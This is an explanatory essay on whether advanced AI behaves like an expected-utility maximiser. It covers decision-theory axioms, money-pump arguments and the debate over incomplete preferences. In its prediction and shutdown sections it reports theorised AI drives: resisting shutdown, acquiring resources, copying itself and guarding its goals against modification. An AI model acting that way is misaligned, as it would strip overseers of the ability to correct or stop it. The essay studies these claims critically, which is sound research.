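# Artificial General Intelligence as a Perfect Rational Agent: How Far Idealised Models Describe Real AI Systems

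## What a perfect rational agent is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Long before anyone was close to building one, researchers tried to work out how it would behave by comparing it with a perfect rational agent, which has consistent preferences, one stable goal and no limit on calculation, and always takes the best action its evidence allows. This comparison was convenient because theorists could prove things about the ideal agent, a mathematical object, when there was no real AGI to inspect. Researchers disagree about how much of what holds for the ideal agent also holds for the systems that companies now build.

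Part of the dispute is about what "rational agent" means. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found that AI researchers have no single definition. Some mean an agent that decides as a human would, others one that gets the best outcome, and others one that reaches a good outcome quickly. Most arguments about advanced AI use a definition from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

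### Choosing under uncertainty

An agent, in the broad sense common in computer science, is anything that can be described by what it perceives and what it does. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian represent an agent as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. The function doesn't specify how the agent chooses that action, so the agent might plan, follow reflexes, or use some other method.

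An agent prefers A to B when it considers A more desirable, and it is indifferent when it considers them equally desirable. Actions rarely have certain results, so decision theorists treat them as lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities can be objective chances, as with dice, or the agent's degrees of confidence. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it to the alternatives. Utility need not measure money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish, because someone who would rather give to charity than eat out has a higher utility for giving.

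To get the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%.

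| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. But suppose the utilities are instead 4 for being dry and encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and free. The outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes, as well as on how the agent ranks them.

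Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the strength of an agent's preferences by the risks it will accept. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, varying the odds until they no longer mind which they get. If they are indifferent at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so a scale from 1 to 5 with Bangkok at 4 carries the same information.

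### Four axioms and a theorem

The holiday method assumes that the person already weighs lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern dropped that assumption. They started from preferences alone and asked what conditions, or axioms, those preferences would have to meet for a utility function to describe them.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People can usually compare two similar flats in this way. But some may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Whether an agent's preferences are complete depends largely on what a preference is. Some economists equate preference with choice, which guarantees completeness because an agent that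 has to pick will pick something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so an agent can pick without having one.

Transitivity means that if an agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it must rank C at least as high as A. This rules out circular preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could keep driving between the three cities, burning fuel, without ending up better off by their own standards.

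Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B, however good A is or bad C is. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 note accept a tiny chance of death for $10, even though many of them say they wouldn't risk their life for that amount at any odds.

Independence means that the choice between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. Someone who prefers Thai food to Italian should still prefer the Thai restaurant when a coin toss will decide whether they go out, because an evening at home would be the same whichever restaurant they had picked.

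The independence axiom sounds hard to object to, yet people regularly violate it. In a well-known example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise in either case. No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. The usual defence is that a 1% risk of nothing feels different when the alternative is certain. Decision theorists still disagree about whether that is a mistake.

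In their representation theorem, Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. In this literature, preference coherence means that a single utility function can represent an agent's preferences.

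The theorem does not restrict what the agent wants, so a machine devoted to counting blades of grass can satisfy every axiom. Nor does it show why an agent should obey the axioms. Arguments that it should usually appeal to money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. The theorem also covers only lotteries whose probabilities are given, like the 60% in the umbrella case. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents that must rely on their own beliefs about what is likely, which required more axioms.

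### Consistency, optimisation and stability

A perfect rational agent must have consistent preferences, as the axioms require, but it must also find the best action, however much computation that takes, and keep one stable goal across situations. Real systems can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

The axioms describe consistent preferences, and the theorem shows that an agent with such preferences can be represented as maximising something. This may not make the agent an optimiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the puzzle that there are many ways of having consistent preferences, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

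Russell and Subramanian have the demand for optimisation in mind when they define perfect rationality as acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given the information acquired so far. This does not require omniscience. A walker who trusts a good forecast, leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked has done nothing irrational. But it does require working out the best action in no time. Calculation always takes time, so they conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments. They mention a chess program that would eventually choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Such a program would run out of time and lose every game, even though its preferences are faultless (a win over a draw, a draw over a loss) and its goal never changes.

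The axioms apply to one set of preferences at a time, so they do not require preferences to be stable. A system can satisfy them with one ranking on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, or with a ranking that changes whenever somebody rephrases the question. Conversely, a person can pursue a stable goal and still violate the axioms. Someone who has saved steadily for retirement for forty years may still give the inconsistent pair of answers in Allais's problem.

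Omohundro argues that a capable enough system would try to keep its utility function unchanged. A new utility function would change everything the system does afterwards, and the result would almost always be worse by its present standards. For example, a book-loving agent that let an arsonist persuade it to love fire would end up burning books. He allows some unusual exceptions. A system in a conflict might benefit from visibly adopting a desire to retaliate, because that would deter attackers. The argument is reasonable for a system that already has a definite goal and can foresee the effects of changing it. It gives much less reason to expect that a system will have a single definite goal.

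### Computing utilities and behaving as if

Suppose two delivery robots drive the same routes every day. One stores probabilities and utilities, calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the action with the highest. The other follows a long list of rules that engineers adjusted until the routes were good. If both robots' choices satisfy the axioms, the representation theorem applies equally to both, even though the second only behaves as if it calculated expected utilities. The usual term, expected utility maximiser, covers both because it means an agent that chooses, or can be described as choosing, the action with the highest probability-weighted value.

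The stronger description follows from the weaker only with an extra premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition: if an agent can be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities, then it really has them. Several philosophers reject this premise, pointing out that the same agent can also be represented as holding beliefs that break the laws of probability and failing to maximise expected utility. The agent's preferences alone do not determine which representation is true.

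This distinction matters for AI. If a system computes with a utility function, engineers could in principle find and edit that component, and it will assign values to options the system has never encountered. An as-if utility function is a summary of the system's choices. It extends to new situations only as far as the system's choices there still satisfy the axioms, and researchers have to check whether they do.

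### How economics and AI came to share the ideal

Economists adopted the perfectly rational agent because it let them prove theorems about markets, despite Herbert Simon's objection that real people and firms have limited time to think. AI researchers began with a logical version. In 1958, John McCarthy proposed that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. By 1983, Jon Doyle was suggesting that AI be defined as the computational study of rational behaviour. Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run exactly, has written that every task requiring intelligence can be expressed as maximising some expected utility.

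Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the mythical perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. They named this new species *machina economicus*. They suggested that economists' theories about how to design markets and incentives might suit AIs better than people, because AIs might come closer to meeting the theories' assumptions. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, Parkes attributed the link between economics and AI to a shared language of utility, probability and reasoning about others.

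The mathematics of machine learning made the analogy seem natural. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists the reward functions and loss functions of AI engineering as equivalents of utility functions. A loss function measures a model's error, so minimising it is like maximising a utility function with the opposite sign. But a loss function guides how a model is adjusted during training, and the finished model does not necessarily compute that function, or any other, when it selects an action.

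### How a language model agent is built

Developers train today's leading AI agents without writing down a utility function over states of the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

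Developers may then fine-tune the base model on examples chosen for a particular use. They also apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that produce rewarded outputs and weakens those that produce penalised ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human judgements of which answers are better. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

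Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model produces an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

The reward is part of training, while the goal arrives as text when someone uses the system and changes from user to user. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures other than those they were trained to meet. Training could still make a model's choices more consistent as a by-product, since contradictory reasoning tends to produce wrong answers. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does, and how far.

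### What the ideal model predicts

Anyone who expects advanced AI to come close to a perfect rational agent must also expect it to behave in some fairly specific ways. Omohundro described most of them in that lecture.

- Nobody can exploit the system. It does not lose resources without compensating benefit by its own values, whether through circular preferences or through a clever opponent's bets.
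- It pursues one goal consistently. The same aim explains its choices across tasks, wordings and stretches of time, and it resists attempts to change that aim.
- It seeks resources and self-preservation, whatever its goal happens to be. Even a chess robot would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no more chess, and it would want more space, time, energy and matter because these help with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) the expectation extends to copying: a system might spread duplicates of itself widely so that the loss of any one matters less.
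- Its remaining errors shrink towards zero. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove "all irrationalities in itself" wherever the cost is not too high, including weaknesses that no rival has yet found. A perfect agent goes wrong only where its evidence misleads it, so as systems approach the ideal, mistakes of every other kind should disappear.

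## The argument that avoiding exploitation makes an agent maximise expected utility

The four axioms describe the preferences of an expected utility maximiser, but they give no reason to think that an AI system would have such preferences. The usual argument is that a system without them would keep losing things it wants. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) argued that self-improvement would make AI systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro said that a system has a vulnerability if its preferences cause it to lose resources without benefit. Software can rewrite itself more easily than a person can, so a capable system would find and remove its vulnerabilities. He thought that a system with none left must maximise the expected value of some utility function. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007),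 he was slightly more cautious and predicted that such systems would strive to approximate rational economic behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument in essays of 2015 and 2019. One of his examples is an agent that pays someone a cent to flip a switch and then another cent to flip it back. He also held that a family of theorems singles out expected utility as the way to avoid this kind of waste.

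The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, restated the argument with two premises:

- **Exploitability.** For each axiom, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- **Avoidance.** An AGI will not be exploitable in this way.

If both premises are true, an AGI satisfies all four axioms, and by the representation theorem it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Bales defines preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A over B, so the conclusion doesn't require the system to store a utility function. He thinks both premises are false as they stand, and he spends much of the paper looking for weaker ones that might be true. The next section considers whether the conclusion would help anyone predict what an AGI does.

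### How a money pump works

Imagine an agent that prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and that would pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with vanilla and ten pence, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vanilla and 1p | strawberry | 9p |
| 2 | strawberry and 1p | chocolate | 8p |
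| 3 | chocolate and 1p | vanilla | 7p |

In each trade, the agent got something it preferred to what it had, even after paying the penny, yet it now has the same ice cream and less money. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has nothing left, without lying or taking any risk. He only needs to know what the agent prefers. Some pumps need no trader, as with Omohundro's driver, who wastes fuel circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

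An agent that sees all three offers coming can do better by accepting the first and refusing the second. That leaves it with strawberry and nine pence, which it prefers to what it had at the start. A general rule of refusing anything worse than what it has already given up would protect it from every pump of this kind, though its preferences would still be circular. The drawback is that the agent has to turn down chocolate, which it prefers to strawberry. So the pump is a good reason to expect that a capable agent won't trade in circles, but a somewhat weaker reason to expect that its preferences aren't circular.

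Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a strict cycle. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but be indifferent between A and C. Suppose it starts with C, pays a dollar to get B, and pays another dollar to get A. The trader then offers C plus a dollar for A, and the agent accepts because it likes C as much as A and gains a dollar. The agent now has C again and one dollar less than it started with.

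The money pump for independence exploits a change of mind partway through a gamble. The people in Allais's problem prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, but many of them value certainty enough to take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a small risk of nothing. Suppose one of them holds a ticket for a draw with a 34% chance of paying $2,400.

1. They pay a cent to swap it for a different ticket. If the same draw comes up, the new ticket gives them 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500, which is a 33% chance overall.
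2. If the draw comes up, they now face a choice between that gamble and $2,400 for certain. They pay another cent for the certain $2,400.

If the draw comes up, they have $2,400 less two cents, and if it doesn't, they have lost one cent. Either way, they would have done better to keep the first ticket. As with the ice cream, an agent can escape by looking ahead, or by making a plan at the start and sticking to it even when it later prefers another option. Philosophers call the second approach resolute choice and disagree about whether it is rational.

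### Paying a penny to avoid an ever smaller risk

The exploitability premise fails most plainly for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. This violates continuity. Now let A⁻ be the same as A except that the agent pays a penny, and assume that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. Writing X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y", and p for any probability below 1, we get:

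A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C

The agent therefore prefers A⁻ to every gamble between A and C. It will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, even one in ten billion. Many people would find this foolish, but the agent isn't sure to lose, because each penny removes a real chance of something it dreads. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable. He takes the case from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and says that nobody has found a proper exploitability argument for continuity.

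Bales doubts that it would work to extend the avoidance premise to quasi-exploitation. An AI that gives human suffering a disvalue in proportion to the number of people who suffer might give infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and it would then pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of that. A swindler might promise such an AI infinite value for £100. But the AI probably wouldn't pay, because it would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether some other use of the £100 offered a better chance of infinite value.

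This is a real gap in the argument, but a small one. Mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity. Bales thinks it reasonable to assume continuity for convenience, as long as we remember that it is an assumption. Over any limited set of choices, an agent that treats one outcome as infinitely bad will behave much like an expected utility maximiser that assigns that outcome a very large negative utility.

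### Gaps in preferences

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), pointed out that a person can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which can be distinguished by slightly improving one option. Someone with no preference between two pots of ten one-dollar bills is indifferent if adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes them choose it. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. In that case they have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

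Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, noted that such gaps are common throughout ordinary life, yet people who have them are irrational under standard theory and get no advice from it. They argued for revising the theory to cover these people.

The money pump against gaps, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, uses three options. A is the egg, B is the album, and A⁻ is the egg less a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A⁻. It faces two choices and knows about both beforehand:

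- **Choice 1:** take A, or go on to choice 2.
- **Choice 2:** take A⁻, or take B.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it might go on to choice 2. There it doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so it might take A⁻. It would then have the egg but be a dollar poorer, when it could have had the egg and kept the dollar. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none.

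But the agent could avoid this loss by taking B at choice 2, which wouldn't go against any of its preferences. In the ice cream case, by contrast, each trade got the agent something it liked better. Thornley proposes a simple policy under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A at choice 1 and prefers A to A⁻, so it takes B.

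Thornley also proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. The policy could do so only if the agent had to reject some option B because it is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier, and settle for an option C that it likes even less than B. Because its strict preferences are transitive, C would also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A in the first place, so the situation never arises.

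One reader found a flaw in the policy's wording. An agent might turn down X for a gamble that looks better, then lose the gamble. A slightly worse version of X may now be the best option available, but the policy forbids choosing it. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since turning down the earlier option.

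Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences require each step. He starts from decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. On that principle, taking A⁻ at choice 2 can't be irrational, because A is no longer available. Yet the whole sequence is irrational, so the mistake must lie in going on to choice 2. Gustafsson infers that a rational agent must always take A when the alternative is a later choice between A⁻ and B, and he builds the stronger pump on this rule.

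Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires. An argument about AI needs a different principle, that advanced systems will actually ignore options they have turned down. Thornley sees no reason to believe this, since an AI with a memory could easily follow his policy and would benefit from it. A reader of his essay thought Gustafsson's rule implausible even for people. The reader argued that if someone finds apples and bananas incomparable, a small risk of later picking a worse banana is no reason to decide now which fruit they prefer, because they can avoid picking the worse banana.

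If gaps are safe, the other axioms lose some of their support too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to move to B and another to move to A, when it could have had A for nothing. An agent with foresight would see that choosing C means ending up with A less two pence, and would choose A. Oddly, it would even pay a penny for A at the start to avoid being in a position to make trades that it would want to make. Thornley was inclined to call that irrational, though it isn't a dominated strategy. He also conceded that the pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming, so there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences in advanced AI.

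### The theorems and what they prove

Many writings on AI risk include the claim that theorems prove an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless a utility function can represent it. The title of Thornley's essay refers to this claim. He went through the results usually cited for it and found that none of them proves it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
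| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents that satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximise expected utility | Any mention of losses or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both preferences and losses |
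| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley found that Omohundro had left out completeness and continuity, and had treated the absence of circular preferences as equivalent to transitivity.

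Many of the essay's readers objected to the title. Some of them use "coherence theorem" for any theorem about coherent agents, and many such theorems exist. Others said that nobody had made the strong claim, or that completeness was a reasonable assumption that writers had simply left unstated. None of these objections shows that the exploitability premise is true. If the argument assumes completeness, it can't also establish it, and completeness is a large part of what it means to say that an AI will maximise expected utility.

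Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he could supply the missing part. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy refuses the trade that would complete the pump. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, avoids domination, and can't be viewed as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley could describe such an agent's preferences in the abstract, but wasn't sure what further detail would satisfy Yudkowsky.

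Charlie Steiner made a subtler objection in the same thread. Thornley's agent has gaps in its preferences, but it remembers its past choices and stays consistent with them. After enough choices, it would look to an observer as if its preferences were complete. Another commenter, Lucius, added that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. Thornley answered that an observer can see a gap from the outside. Suppose the agent has taken A and turned down B. From then on it must refuse anything worse than B, but it may still lack a preference between A and B, and between A and a slightly improved B. Its preferences would look complete only after it had made a very wide range of decisions, which might never happen.

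Bales's view is closer to Steiner's. He wants to model how an AGI behaves, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether an AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. For modelling behaviour, he suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds. He says this in a footnote and doesn't defend it at length, so it is only weak evidence against Thornley.

### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

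Even if an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation, it might gain by removing those gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with two people who share a pizza. The pizza starts with one topping. Someone occasionally offers to swap it for another, and either person can veto the swap.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
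|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the pair act like one agent with gaps in its preferences. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni. No single utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but both John and David prefer pepperoni.

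John and David would do better to sign a contract. John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. One of the two moves might come up much more often than the other, which would make the contract unfair. So they let chance decide whether each veto lapses, with probabilities that keep the frequency of anchovy the same as before. The only overall change is that they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to complete them. They present this as a sketch and mention several problems, such as its assumptions that both people expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they sign the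 contract but not when they trade.

Thornley replied that a better decision rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule, would capture the gain without a contract. Under this rule, the agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better on one of its utility functions and no worse on the others, and it chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. If the pair can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they accept anchovy and then pepperoni, and their preferences still have gaps. If they can't see it, they miss out without knowing it, so they have no reason to change. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

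Wentworth thought this relied too much on small, tidy decision problems, since a real-world agent can think ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley said that such an agent can treat each choice as a gamble over what might follow and apply the same rule. He also showed that filling a gap doesn't always help. Suppose an agent that can't see ahead has a gap between A and B, and takes A with probability p. There is a 50% chance that taking A is a mistake, because B would have led to an improved A, and a 50% chance that taking B is a mistake, because A would have led to an improved B. The agent's chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to A or to B gains nothing. If the chances are instead 60% and 40%, always choosing B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%, but only foresight could reduce it further.

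Not losing money is a fairly weak requirement, and one participant in the discussion of Thornley's essay noted that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent with gaps in its preferences never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain if it follows his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that was not worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. The proof covers decisions with known outcomes and decisions under uncertainty. It assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

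Petersen also asked whether following the rule would gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, a process he calls trammelling. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will reach the hay, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. If unforeseen options keep appearing, some gaps can close in practice, but he proved a limit on how many. However much hay and water turn up, the mule will end up making an arbitrary choice between the best hay and the best water.

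Wentworth still objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley hopes to train AI systems to have gaps in their preferences so that they will let people shut them down. An AI that has arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might act to stop anyone from pressing it.

Thornley and Petersen make the stronger case about what is possible. An agent can have gaps in its preferences, avoid every sure loss, and still not be an expected utility maximiser, so the exploitability premise is false for completeness as well as for continuity. It is much less clear whether real AI systems will keep such gaps. Thornley's reply leaves one case in which the gaps might still close, where a far-sighted process shapes the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell suggest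 that training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, could be such a process. How far it would close the gaps depends on which choices the system meets in training, and we can't learn that from a theorem.

### Whether a capable system would remove every flaw

Even if every violation of the axioms, including completeness, made an agent exploitable, the argument would still need the avoidance premise. To support it, Omohundro relied on self-modification, but Bales isn't sure that an AGI would modify itself in this way, so he gives a broader argument. Engineers will work hard to make AI systems more competent, markets will favour the competent ones, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should eliminate exploitability.

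Bales thinks the pressure to avoid exploitation is real but doubts that it is enough to make an agent fully maximise expected utility. Companies face strong competitive pressure too, and many boards still decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each person's preferences are consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has circular preferences and someone could in theory exploit it. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because this seldom causes trouble or because voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence may not make an agent more consistent either. Some research suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because a mind that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales calls these points far from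 decisive, and the comparison with animals is especially loose, since an animal has far fewer kinds of choice in which to be inconsistent.

His main argument weighs the benefits of being unexploitable against the drawbacks. An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will ever offer. Somebody could money-pump an AGI with circular preferences about a rare mineral only if they knew about those preferences, wanted to exploit them, and had some of the mineral. Some losses need no exploiter, as with the driver circling between three cities, but these give the agent a reason to fix only the flaws it is likely to run into. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AGI could also use the methods people usually use on each other, such as lies, threats, economic power or better information, all of which work on a victim whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

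Making a system's preferences consistent enough to prevent exploitation also takes effort that could have gone into something more useful. For example, teaching the system to understand financial markets would protect it from a much more common way of losing money.

Computation is another difficulty. If an agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world, working out which action has the highest expected utility is intractable, meaning that the calculation quickly outgrows any realistic computer. Some researchers argue that this also applies to agents that only behave as if they maximise expected utility, because always giving the right answer would require solving the intractable problem somehow. Bales thinks this objection goes too far. An agent can use a coarser picture of the world, which makes the calculation manageable but loses detail. It can also use a shortcut that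 comes close to the right answer, in which case expected utility theory would still describe it fairly well. He therefore thinks intractability makes perfect consistency harder to achieve but doesn't by itself refute the exploitation argument.

The last disadvantage would fall on the system itself. Suppose an AGI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is deciding how to train its successor. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. Suppose it prefers A to C. It will then be willing to pay to get A instead of C, which the AGI would see as paying to make things worse, since it prefers C to A. This is awkward for Omohundro, who also argued that systems will protect their goals from modification. A system with circular preferences can't remove the circle without changing something it wants, so the drive to protect its goals conflicts with the drive to repair them.

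Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He doesn't quantify either, and both could change. For example, an adversary that had an AGI's source code could search it for exploitable preferences, and other AI systems might be much better at this than people. But the avoidance premise requires a system with no exploitable flaws, and it is hard to see why anyone, including the system itself, would accept the drawbacks of achieving that.

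### Errors that humans could spot

A weaker premise is easier to defend. Bales suggests that an AGI might behave as if it maximises expected utility only in the situations it is most likely to meet, or only where somebody is likely to exploit it. Since it will operate among humans, it might be immune only to exploitation that humans can carry out. He connects this with Yudkowsky's 2015 essay *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. The word "appear" matters because a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, may still have flaws. But if a human could find a way to pump it by looking at its choices, it could presumably have found the same flaw first and dealt with it. Similarly, a very strong chess player makes mistakes, but a weak player can't point them out.

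Most of the objections to the avoidance premise don't apply to this version. It doesn't require the system to solve intractable problems, because the humans watching can't solve them either. It also doesn't require the system to prepare for trades that nobody would think of offering.

The argument assumes that a system which can detect a flaw in itself will also be able and willing to remove it. People often know about their own inconsistencies and keep them, because changing would be hard or because they care about both sides of the conflict. An AGI with circular preferences is in much the same position. It might learn to refuse the trades that would hurt it, and a human would then find nothing to exploit even though its preferences were still circular.

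The weaker premise also supports a weaker conclusion. An agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's policy makes no mistake for an observer to spot, so a system can appear faultless to humans without being an expected utility maximiser. The premise also depends on the system being much more capable than the people watching it. An AGI only about as capable as a human would not have this advantage, and humans are quite good at finding each other's mistakes.

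## What the expected utility model predicts

Even if someone repairs the exploitation argument, and we accept that an AGI will behave as if it maximises expected utility, we may need further assumptions to predict what it will do. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. If so, expected utility maximisation alone doesn't support the many worrying predictions that come from imagining a maximiser, such as that an AGI will resist being switched off.

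### A robot that only twitches

Shah's example was a robot that only twitches. A random number generator drives its motors, so at each moment it twitches either its left arm (L) or its right arm (R). Over three moments there are eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. If the robot happens to twitch LRR, we can write down a utility function that gives LRR a utility of 1 and the other seven histories 0. The robot has maximised this function, because 1 is the highest possible score. If it had twitched RLR, we could have written a different function that fitted just as well.

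The construction also works for a machine that reacts to its surroundings. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action:

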